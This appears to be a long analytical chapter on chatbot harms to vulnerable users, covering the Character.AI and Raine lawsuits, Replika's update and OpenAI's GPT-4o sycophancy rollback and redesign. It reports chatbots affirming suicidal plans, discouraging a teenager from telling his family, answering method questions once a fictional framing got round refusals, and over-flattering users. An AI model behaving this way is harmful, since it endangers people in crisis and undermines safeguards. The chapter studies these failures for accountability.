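Chai's founder, William Beauchamp, acknowledged the death and said the company was working to make the chatbot safer. Chai began to show a supportive message beneath conversations on potentially unsafe topics, but journalists at Vice soon found that the app would still give dangerous information when asked. In March 2026, three years after the company had promised to improve, Australia's eSafety Commissioner reported that Chai had not directed users to support services after detecting self-harm in their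 messages.

### Sewell Setzer III

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. For months he had talked to a Character.AI character based on Daenerys Targaryen, a queen in *Game of Thrones*, and had grown deeply attached to it. In October 2024, The New York Times reported that he had seen a therapist but preferred to discuss his problems with the character.

In one of them he wrote that he sometimes thought about killing himself. The character told him not to talk like that and said it would die if it lost him. The reply opposed what he was considering, so it was not over-affirmation, but the reason it gave him to live was the character's need for him. It never stepped out of the role to suggest that he talk to an adult.

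In their last exchange he wrote about coming home to the character, and it asked him to do so as soon as possible. In her lawsuit, his mother presents this as encouragement to die. The words are ambiguous, and a model playing a distant lover would give much the same reply to a user who was not talking about suicide. A keyword filter would have missed his message, but software that considered his earlier messages would have had a better chance of catching it.

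His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024. She alleged that Character.AI had marketed a dangerous and untested product to children, that its design was addictive, and that her son had become increasingly isolated as he used it. Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders earlier that year and licensed its technology, replied that it had not created or managed the app. Character.AI said it was heartbroken by the death and had added a pop-up directing users to a suicide prevention line when they typed certain phrases.

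Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected its characters' output as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the suit proceed. She was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech, although she accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. She did not settle the constitutional question or decide whether the app had caused the death.

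In January 2026, before any trial, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and other families on undisclosed terms. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, says the suits accused the platform of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide. The settlement left the free speech question open for later cases, including those against OpenAI.

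In December 2024, Character.AI introduced a separate model for users under 18, with stricter filters, a notice after an hour of continuous use and clearer reminders that the characters were not real. Some users complained that the characters had become too restrictive and lost their personality. Kentucky's attorney general sued the company in January 2026, alleging that the characters endangered children, and Pennsylvania sued in May over characters that presented themselves as licensed doctors, including psychiatrists. Neither state had proved its allegations in court.

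### How companions compare in a crisis

Brewster and colleagues examined how companion apps usually respond to young people in danger, which individual deaths can't show. Their 2025 study in JAMA Network Open compared companion apps with general assistants on simulated adolescent health crises, including suicidal thoughts. The companion apps were less likely to respond appropriately and less likely to refer the young person to help.

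The persona is one likely reason for the gap between companion apps and general assistants. A character written as a medieval queen has no natural way to bring up a crisis line, so the model has to break the role to do it. The companies behind general assistants also tend to have more money for safety work. The use of simulated crises doesn't obviously explain the gap, because any difference from what teenagers really write would affect both kinds of chatbot.

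### Replika's update of February 2023

In early February 2023, Italy's data protection authority barred Replika from using Italians' data. It cited risks to emotionally vulnerable people and to minors, whom the app did not keep out of sexual conversations. Within days, Replika's developer, Luka, removed erotic role-play, a subscription feature, for users everywhere. Companions that had been affectionate suddenly refused intimacy. Roughly half of Replika's users were in romantic relationships with their companions, according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024).

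Users described grief comparable to that of losing a human partner. De Freitas and other researchers treated the update as a natural experiment, because it reached everyone at once and users had not chosen it. Posts related to mental health rose fivefold, from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts on Replika's Reddit forum. *Alignment Is Not Enough* describes this as the first causal evidence of its kind. People who post there are likely to be unusually devoted users, posts about mental health remained rare even after the increase, and such a post is not a diagnosis. Still, the timing makes it hard to attribute the rise to anything but the update.

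Eugenia Kuyda, who ran Luka, said Replika had never been intended for erotic conversation. Users pointed out that Luka had used sexually suggestive advertisements to attract them. That spring the company restored erotic conversation for people who had joined before February.

The regulator's concern about children was reasonable and gave Luka a good reason to check ages, but it did not require the company to change adults' companions overnight without warning. The update introduced a new refusal, which hurt more than one from ChatGPT would because it seemed to come from a partner.

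For a few users, companion apps may have relieved suicidal thoughts as well as loneliness. In a study published in npj Mental Health Research in 2024, Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. The students were lonelier than students in general and reported a high level of social support from the app. Thirty of them, about 3%, said that Replika had stopped their suicidal thoughts.

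The survey is weak evidence of how often companions prevent suicide, because it had no comparison group and missed anyone who had quit the app because it made them feel worse. De Freitas and colleagues make a similar objection to correlational studies of this kind. No one can check the thirty students' belief that they might have died without a chatbot, or the Belgian widow's belief that her husband would have lived without one. It would be inconsistent to take one belief seriously and dismiss the other. If the students are right, an abrupt change to a companion could endanger some of the people who depend on it most.

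### Character.AI closes open-ended chat to minors

In late October 2025, about two weeks after California enacted a law on companion chatbots, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from chatting freely with its characters. The ban took effect on 25 November. The company gave nearly four weeks' notice and limited teenagers' daily chat time until then, a gentler approach than Replika's. Teenagers could still read their old conversations and make videos and images. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* quotes a statement in which the company called the measures "extraordinary steps" and more conservative in many respects than its peers'.

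There is little public evidence of how the teenagers fared. Some probably switched to other companion apps or to ChatGPT, and others may have given a false age. A fair assessment would follow the same young people before and after the ban, and count both those who turned back to friends and those who lost their only confidant.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The ban may have contributed by removing some of its keenest users, but the company also cited high development costs and potential liabilities from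 lawsuits.

Character.AI warned in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind the platform down if it found no suitable buyer, and linked to support resources for users. Adults could therefore lose all their characters at once. A sale raised a further problem, because part of the app's value lay in what people had confided to it. In November, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026) reported that the proposed sale included more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected that the terms did not protect users' conversations.

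An investment fund's new company won Character.AI's bankruptcy auction in December and plans to keep the app running. Adult users would keep their characters and chat histories if the bankruptcy court approves the sale at a hearing on 7 and 8 December. Character.AI says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that it will not transfer any accounts or data belonging to users under 18. The new owner would therefore not receive what teenagers told the chatbots, but teenagers would probably also lose the old conversations they had been allowed to keep.

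## The death of Adam Raine and the lawsuits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had confided in ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, rather than in a character on a companion app. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, found the conversations on his devices after his death. In August 2025 they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

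Most of what the public knows about those conversations comes from the *First Amended Complaint*, which the Raines' lawyers at Edelson PC wrote to win a case. OpenAI objected in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint had quoted "selective portions" of the chats, but it did not call the quotations false. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, and in December 2025 the Raines chose to keep only part of them sealed.

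### From homework to confidences

Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for geometry, chemistry and history. He also asked it about universities, medical careers and the rules for teenage drivers. In late autumn he wrote that he felt lonely and anxious, that he felt no happiness, and that he had felt nothing when his dog and grandmother died. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and asked whether he wanted to explore his feelings. Many adults who now confide in a chatbot also started with practical tasks.

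Little in these early replies looks harmful. When Adam wrote that life was meaningless, ChatGPT compared his outlook to absurdism and asked what still mattered to him, a question a teacher or an aunt might well have asked. He answered that he lived for his family. The Raines' lawyers object that ChatGPT never directed him elsewhere for help at this stage.

In December 2024, Adam Raine told ChatGPT that he found it calming to know that suicide was possible. By March 2025 he was spending nearly four hours a day on the service. By his parents' lawyers' count, he told it about four suicide attempts between 22 March and 4 April. He wrote that nobody else knew. ChatGPT sometimes urged him to get medical attention or reach out to someone. According to his parents, OpenAI's systems never ended a conversation with him.

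### What the Raines allege went wrong

The Raines allege that ChatGPT affirmed Adam's despair, discouraged him from telling other people and gave him dangerous information. A developer would have to fix each of these in a different way.

ChatGPT's replies to his despair got worse over time, though not steadily. In December it told him that there was no shame in his thoughts and that many anxious people find relief in imagining an "escape hatch". Most of that is validation, and some therapists might say something similar, but a therapist would then have asked whether he was thinking of acting on it. A better reply in March told him that he was describing active suicidal ideation and that the part of him that hesitated was worth listening to. In April he described when he planned to die, and ChatGPT replied that this "makes complete sense", which is clearly over-affirmation. It also told him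 that he did not owe his parents his survival, and offered to help him write them a letter. The complaint gives two different dates for that exchange, which is one of several reasons to want the full transcripts.

ChatGPT's quoted replies about confiding in other people are hard to defend. When Adam said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it answered that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". After Adam had a difficult talk with his mother, ChatGPT said it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her for now. Minutes later he wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plan where someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, and added, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." The lawyers left out some words from the middle of that reply, and those words might soften it. Even so, Adam was proposing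 to let someone find out and intervene, which is the purpose of a crisis referral, and ChatGPT advised against it.

The Raines also allege that from January ChatGPT answered detailed questions about ways to die. At one point it resisted and gave crisis resources, but it answered after Adam said he was building a character. ChatGPT had earlier offered to help if his questions were for a piece of writing, so his lawyers argue that it had shown him how to get around its safeguards. In Adam's last conversation with ChatGPT, it answered practical questions about his preparations. Making a chatbot less warm would not fix this, since a cold one could supply the same facts.

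OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages on Adam's account for self-harm, according to Edelson PC, and scored 181 of them above 50% and 23 above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April. Dozens of high scores from one account are much stronger evidence of danger than any single message, and even a strict threshold would have identified Adam's account. The firm doesn't say how many other accounts had similar records, so it is unclear how many false alarms such a threshold would have caused. The same system scored Adam's last photograph at 0% for self-harm risk, apparently because it assessed the image without the earlier months of messages.

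### The instruction to keep talking

The Raines blame a change in OpenAI's instructions to its models. From July 2022, OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to decline self-harm content with a line such as "I can't answer that". In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, the model Adam used, OpenAI replaced this rule with instructions to give users who discussed suicide a space to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care in risky situations. The Raines' lawyers argue that the company wanted longer conversations.

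The old rule was narrower than the family's lawyers suggest. It defined self-harm content as material that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. That probably covers a request for methods, but it doesn't obviously cover a boy writing that he is lonely and thinks about dying. The 2024 instruction told ChatGPT to keep talking to the user, but also not to encourage or enable self-harm. The lawyers call these two parts contradictory, and they do conflict when a user keeps asking for dangerous facts. But crisis counsellors routinely stay in a conversation without providing such facts. A model that had followed both parts would have kept talking to Adam without telling him anything he could use to hurt himself.

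His father wants a stricter rule. Matthew Raine (2025) wrote in answer to senators' questions that minors and ChatGPT should not have conversations about self-harm, "period". If OpenAI had enforced such a rule, Adam would not have received the replies his parents complain of. He also could not have told ChatGPT about his attempts, and he had told no one else. He might then have told his family or found a different chatbot.

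### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. It called Raine's death a tragedy and argued that a full reading of the chats showed the death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

OpenAI's best-known argument is that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. His parents partly agree, since their complaint describes ChatGPT responding to his most explicit messages with gentle suggestions to reach out for help. But 100 referrals is not many for a log of this size. It is about one for every four flagged messages, if the referrals were replies to those messages. By the Raines' count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did.

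OpenAI also said that Adam had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT. The complaint supports this, because it quotes him telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. ChatGPT is therefore very unlikely to have started his suicidal thoughts, though it could have made them worse.

According to OpenAI, Adam had found information about suicide elsewhere, including on at least one other AI platform. OpenAI also said that he had reached out to people he trusted and that, by his own account, they had ignored him. The complaint describes one such case, in which Adam told ChatGPT that he had tried to get his mother to notice an injury and she had said nothing. She may not have seen it. ChatGPT replied that the moment felt like confirmation of his worst fears, when it could have suggested that he tell her about the injury.

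OpenAI's misuse argument is the least convincing part of its answer to the lawsuit. In a passage quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the company attributed the harm at least partly to Adam's misuse and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. It also noted that its terms prohibit asking for advice about self-harm. But OpenAI had already written instructions for how ChatGPT should respond to suicidal users, so it plainly expected some. A clause in the terms of use is also unlikely to restrain a 16-year-old who is planning suicide.

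### How referrals and harmful replies end up in the same log

OpenAI published a blog post about its safeguards on the day the Raines sued (Watwe, 2025, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). The company acknowledged that they work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It wrote that ChatGPT might correctly name a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later might give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

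This is plausible given how an LLM produces text. The model generates each reply from the conversation so far and whatever the software has stored about the user. Safety training makes a referral likely after certain kinds of message, but a referral in one reply does not guarantee that the next reply will be consistent with it. In a long exchange full of intimacy and agreement with dark thoughts, more of the same becomes likely. Safety training has to outweigh all of that text, and it probably included few conversations as long as Adam's.

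Repetition would cause failures even if the safeguards never weakened. Suppose a model handles 99.9% of dangerous messages safely and each reply is independent of the others. The chance that it handles 1,000 such messages in a row safely is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Real replies are not independent, and a user who rephrases a question after each refusal makes a failure more likely.

OpenAI's own tests show that single-prompt tests can miss failures. According to Edelson PC, the company's documentation for GPT-5 suggests that GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions when testers sent single prompts, but 73.5% in a multi-turn test. The multi-turn test may also have used harder requests, so conversation length may not explain the whole drop.

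A reply can also contain both a referral and a harmful answer. The Raines allege that ChatGPT sometimes included crisis resources in messages that described suicide methods. A count of referrals includes those messages. It also includes advice to talk to someone he trusted on the same terms as any other referral, even though ChatGPT had advised Adam against confiding in his mother.

### Three deaths that differ from Adam's

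Zane Shamblin was 23 and had recently completed a master's degree at Texas A&M University when he died in July 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him in his final hours, with lines such as "you're not rushing, you're just ready". Because he was an adult, a ban on discussing self-harm with minors would not have protected him. His case also depends less on how months of conversation are interpreted, because that line endorsed his decision to die, if the quotation is fair. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked people to "reserve judgment" on such lawsuits because initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

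Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, died in February 2025. She had talked for months with a ChatGPT therapist persona called Harry, which advised her to seek more help. Her parents found the conversations five months after her death. The main problem in her case was that nobody who could have intervened knew what she had told the chatbot.

A human therapist who believes a client is in imminent danger can arrange emergency care, and in many places can break confidentiality to do so. If chatbots alerted someone automatically, some users would probably stop mentioning suicide to them. In February 2026, OpenAI announced a voluntary alert feature that lets adults name a trusted contact who may be notified. This is a sensible compromise, but it helps only people who set it up in advance.

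Jonathan Gavalas, 36, died in October 2025 after long conversations with Google's Gemini. His father has sued Google, alleging that Gemini convinced his son that he was on a covert mission to free his sentient AI wife, and that the conversations led him to attempt a mass-casualty attack near Miami International Airport. Google replied that Gemini had made clear that it was an AI and had referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times. This resembles OpenAI's defence in the Raine case, but it has a further weakness because a hotline number does not correct a delusion, and someone who believes he is on a secret mission has no obvious reason to call it.

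### The lawsuits as of December 2026

Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November 2025. The plaintiffs blamed ChatGPT for suicides and harmful delusions, including among people with no earlier mental health problems (Fortune, 2025).

On 3 February 2026 a judge in San Francisco coordinated 12 cases, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). Coordination lets one judge manage the evidence and legal arguments that the cases share, while each plaintiff keeps a separate claim. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which is suing over Stein-Erik Soelberg's killing of his mother. The order paused all 12 cases until a coordination judge took over, including the Raines' case, which was filed more than two months before most of the others. It did not address whether the allegations were true. At least three of the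 12 plaintiffs are living users suing over harm to themselves, so there are fewer deaths than cases.

By 1 December 2026, the coordinated group before Judge Ethan Schulman had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Many of the suits follow a common template. For example, Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in June by the mother of a 24-year-old Canadian woman, lists the same seven legal claims as the Raines' complaint.

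Four private plaintiffs filed suit on 14 October, the same day as eight state attorneys general. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that the private suits were expected to join the coordinated group. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued later that month, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that was keeping her alive.

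One of the October suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor and romanticised the deaths of ancient Stoics. He also alleges that when Mathias asked whether he should kill himself, ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services, and that it later helped him schedule posts to appear after his death. His father points out that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions, but this proves little because they are standard terms in ancient ethics. The date of Mathias's death matters more because he died a year after Adam, when OpenAI had already announced new safeguards. If the logs support his father's account, those safeguards did not work for him.

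A central dispute in the coordinated cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was not careless, whereas someone suing over a service generally has to prove negligence. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. The families argue that its memory, its human-like manner and its tendency to agree are design defects. If a court accepts that ChatGPT is a product, California law allows a jury to weigh a design's risks against its benefits and against feasible alternatives. The jury would have to consider whether OpenAI could have built a chatbot that kept listening to Adam without agreeing with him about dying.

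### Did ChatGPT cause these deaths?

A complete, authentic log can prove what a user wrote, what the chatbot replied and when, and can show what the company's detection software registered at the time. It cannot establish causation, which depends on what the user would have done without those replies.

The answer also depends on which alternative ChatGPT is compared with. Adam might have had no chatbot, one that refused to discuss suicide, or one that kept talking but withheld information about methods and urged him to tell his mother. His chances of survival might differ in each case. The claim that ChatGPT was badly designed mainly concerns the last two, because it rests on a comparison with a safer product that OpenAI could have built. OpenAI's evidence that he was already suicidal does little to show how he would have fared with that product.

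Some of the Raines' causal evidence is weak. They point out that Adam's use rose sharply after OpenAI changed its instructions in February 2025, and that his messages about self-harm increased tenfold. But a boy whose crisis was deepening for other reasons would also have written more, and more often about self-harm.

The evidence about the information ChatGPT gave Adam is better, because his actions can indicate whether he used it. The Raines allege that his account of one attempt matched what ChatGPT had described. OpenAI can reply that he had other sources and might simply have gone back to them if ChatGPT had refused.

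The evidence about disclosure may be the strongest. Two weeks before his death, Raine proposed a specific step that could have alerted his family, and ChatGPT asked him not to take it. Nobody knows whether he would otherwise have taken that step, or whether his family could have kept him safe. But that reply is more directly linked to his death than the months of sympathetic conversation are.

The number of suicides among ChatGPT users is much weaker evidence of harm than it seems. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. At the world average rate of roughly 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year, about 81,000 of them would die by suicide annually even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. This is a rough estimate, because users differ from the world population in age and health. Still, many of those people would have left behind conversations about despair, some of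 them containing terrible replies.

People who talk to a chatbot for hours about their distress are already at higher risk of suicide than average. In a hypothetical group of a million such users with an annual suicide rate of 30 per 100,000, about 300 would die in a year without any influence from the chatbot. If the chatbot raised the rate by a tenth, there would be 330 deaths. The 30 extra deaths would be hard to detect, because a total of 300 commonly varies by about 17 in either direction by chance. Nobody could tell from the totals which deaths were the extra ones, either. With no other information, the probability that any one of the 330 deaths would not have happened without the chatbot is 30 in 330, or about 9%.

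In practice, the circumstances of each death matter, so the average of 9% should not be applied both to a death after one question about homework and to a death after the chatbot endorsed a plan. Details of the person's life matter too, which gives OpenAI a legitimate reason to ask about Adam's history. But its request for footage of his memorial services and a list of attendees went well beyond that. California courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, and it can be one even when other causes contributed. The Raines therefore don't have to prove that their son was well before he started using ChatGPT, or that nothing else went wrong in his life.

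Evidence that chatbots help users on average would not settle the matter either. Suppose that in the invented group the chatbot prevented 40 suicides and contributed decisively to 30 others. Total deaths would fall by 10, and a study of the whole group might find a small benefit or no effect. Thirty families would still be right that their relative would have survived if the chatbot had been safer.

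Researchers could get better evidence by comparing the chat logs of people who died with those of people at similar risk who survived, and checking whether endorsement of a plan or advice to keep it secret was more common among those who died. OpenAI could also take Adam's conversation up to the point just before the worst replies, run the model he used on it many times, and count how often it produced something similar. That would show whether those replies were rare or typical of the model, but not what Adam would have done if he had received different ones.

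## GPT-4o: the April 2025 update, the redesign and the withdrawal

Two weeks after Adam Raine's death, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model he had used. The company withdrew the update within days because it had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI then published two accounts of what had gone wrong, which show how a company can build an over-affirming chatbot without meaning to.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledged that the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them. These affirmations praised the illness itself, unlike Tessa's dieting tips, which most people could have read without harm.

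### How OpenAI trained the model to please

After a model has learned from a large body of text, OpenAI trains it on good answers written by people or by other models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, and the training software scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written rules, and whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

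For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to reward replies that agree with them. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial in separate tests, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

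In a hypothetical example, a user wants to cut off contact with a sister after one quarrel, and the model can either agree or challenge the plan. The training software scores each reply for quality and for user approval, then takes a weighted average of the two scores.

| Reply | Quality | User approval | Total if approval has 20% of the weight | Total if approval has 40% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
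| Agreeing | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Challenging | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

If *w* is the weight on approval, the agreeing reply scores 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w*, or 0.6 + 0.3*w*. The challenging reply scores 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w*, or 0.8 − 0.3*w*. The scores are equal when *w* is one third. Above that, training favours the agreeing reply, even though the challenging reply is still better.

Now suppose approval starts with 20% of the weight and three changes each add six percentage points. The challenging reply still scores higher after any one change, which brings the weight to 26%, but the agreeing reply scores higher after all three, which bring it to 38%. A team that tested the changes one at a time would miss this switch. Real training involves more signals and messier scores, but this is roughly the interaction OpenAI described. Reinforcement learning can also turn a small difference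 in scores into a large difference in behaviour, because it keeps pushing the model towards whichever reply scores higher.

OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. A user who immediately rates advice about a quarrel with their sister can't yet know how the quarrel will turn out. OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That should help with advice that people come to regret, but it would help less when users never learn that the advice was bad, or when they are thoroughly satisfied with a chatbot that has replaced their friends.

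### What the tests missed

OpenAI checks a new model in several ways before launch. It runs automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and of how the model chats. It also runs safety tests, which at the time concentrated on malicious users but included questions about suicide. Experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it feels to use. OpenAI then runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of people on the old one.

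The April update generally did well in automated tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. The A/B result was weaker evidence than it appeared, because the test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had just trained the model on the same kind of rating, so the model could be expected to score well.

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Several staff who tried the model noticed that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI weighed their unease against good metrics and launched the update.

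The company later called this "the wrong call", though that is easier to see in hindsight. Testers have many vague misgivings, and a company that stopped for all of them would release very little. The more serious failing was that OpenAI had no measurement that could have confirmed or dispelled this misgiving. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* reports that the February 2025 edition of the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave, already included a rule against sycophancy. But nobody at OpenAI was checking before each launch whether the model followed it.

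### The rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. That night it quickly reduced the worst of the behaviour by changing the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before a conversation begins. On Monday it started to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so the fault reached a great many people even though it lasted less than a week.

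OpenAI promised to treat a model's bad behaviour, including personality problems, as a reason to block a launch, even when testers' judgement was the only evidence. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models early, and announce small updates as well as large ones. It admitted that many people now used ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had seen less of a year before.

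All of this addressed the update, but the rollback only returned ChatGPT to an earlier GPT-4o, probably much the same model that Adam Raine had talked to in his last weeks. That version was more balanced than the update, as OpenAI said, but the replies that Adam's parents complain of all came before the update's release on 25 April. In August, Psychiatric Times (2025) quoted OpenAI's broader admission that its chatbot had been "too agreeable" and had not recognised signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

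### GPT-5 and the protests

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested so strongly that the company soon restored the old model for paying subscribers. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) attributes the reaction partly to attachment to a model known for pleasing people. In a later explanation, OpenAI (2026) said some subscribers had told it that they needed more time to move creative work to a new model and that they preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

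The protests were awkward for OpenAI. In May it had concluded from its experience with GPT-4o that it should not take users' approval at face value, and three months later some of its paying customers were demanding the model back. These customers did not necessarily want sycophancy. GPT-4o was both warm and agreeable, so they might have missed being listened to, being agreed with, or simply a familiar voice.

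GPT-5's cooler manner did not make it safe. OpenAI later tested the 15 August release on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, and only 27% of the replies met the company's own standard.

### Switching models in mid-conversation

On 2 September, a week after the Raines sued, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) set out a plan to route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained the routing in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. The system chose a model for each message, so another model could answer a message that touched on an emotional subject, and the user's chosen model would return afterwards. When asked, ChatGPT would say which model was active.

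Turley was responding to "strong reactions" from people who used GPT-4o. They had chosen that model, often for its warmth, but the system could switch them to another just when they wrote something painful. Routing is much gentler than a refusal because the conversation continues, but a person who has grown attached to one model may feel that someone else has taken their confidant's place. Showing a notice at every switch would have been more honest than telling users only when they asked, though it would also have interrupted them more.

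The September plan included parental controls within a month. These let a parent link their account to a teenager's, limit its use, and receive an alert if OpenAI found signs of acute distress. The controls depend on the parent knowing about the account and the teenager agreeing to the link. The teenagers who most need someone to be alerted may be among the least likely to have linked accounts, because they may be hiding their conversations.

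### The redesign of October 2025

OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Over the preceding months, more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors had helped by writing ideal replies to users in distress, rating different models' replies or advising on the approach. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, which it used to train the model and measure the result.

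OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the company's first estimates of how many users show signs of serious trouble and reported how much the model had improved.

| OpenAI's figures | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users who show possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Fall in undesired replies in everyday use, compared with GPT-5 in August | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
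| Fall in undesired replies as judged by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Acceptable replies in an automated test, GPT-5 before and after the update | 27% and 92% | 77% and 91% | 50% and 97% |

The percentages in the first row are small, but they apply to a user base that eWeek's *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT to Better Respond to Mental Health Crises* (2025) put at 800 million. On that basis, about 560,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 1.2 million showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap, so the figures can't be added to get a total.

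OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods improved. When cases are this rare, false alarms can easily outnumber them, so a company that only counted its flags could overstate the problem several times over. A detector that missed indirect remarks would understate it. OpenAI's numbers are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

#### How much better did the replies get?

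OpenAI reported reductions of 65% to 80% in bad replies but did not publish the rate before the improvement. If 10% of replies to suicidal users had been bad, a 65% reduction would leave 3.5%, while a starting rate of 1% would leave 0.35%. Assuming 1.2 million such users a week and one important reply to each, there would be 42,000 bad replies a week in the first case and 4,200 in the second.

The clinicians' verdict deserves more weight than the automated scores because people with relevant training read the replies. They reviewed more than 1,800 replies and judged the new model clearly better than GPT-4o, but by 39% to 52%, which Platformer took as a sign that OpenAI still had work to do. The automated scores improved far more. On psychosis and mania, unacceptable replies fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of nearly 90%. The two results are compatible because the clinicians compared the new model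 with GPT-4o, while the automated test compared it with the August version of GPT-5.

There are also two reasons to discount the automated scores somewhat. First, OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad replies. If it chose them by looking at where earlier models failed, the old score was bound to be low and almost any new model would have improved on it. Second, the company graded the model against the same guides it had used to train it. The April A/B test had a similar weakness, although guides written with clinicians' help are a much better standard than users' thumbs-up ratings.

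Reasonable clinicians also differ on the standard. When they judged whether a reply was desirable, they reached the same verdict 71% to 77% of the time. A score of 97% on emotional reliance therefore means that the model closely follows OpenAI's version of good practice, not that nearly every clinician would approve of nearly every reply.

When the Raines sued, OpenAI admitted that long conversations were a weak point. It later built a set of difficult long conversations and estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in them. That is a substantial improvement if it holds in real use, though it still allows for up to one failure in twenty in those conversations. Later independent tests by Transluce, a research organisation, found that newer models respond much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggle with fiction and role-play about suicide.

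#### What the new replies look like

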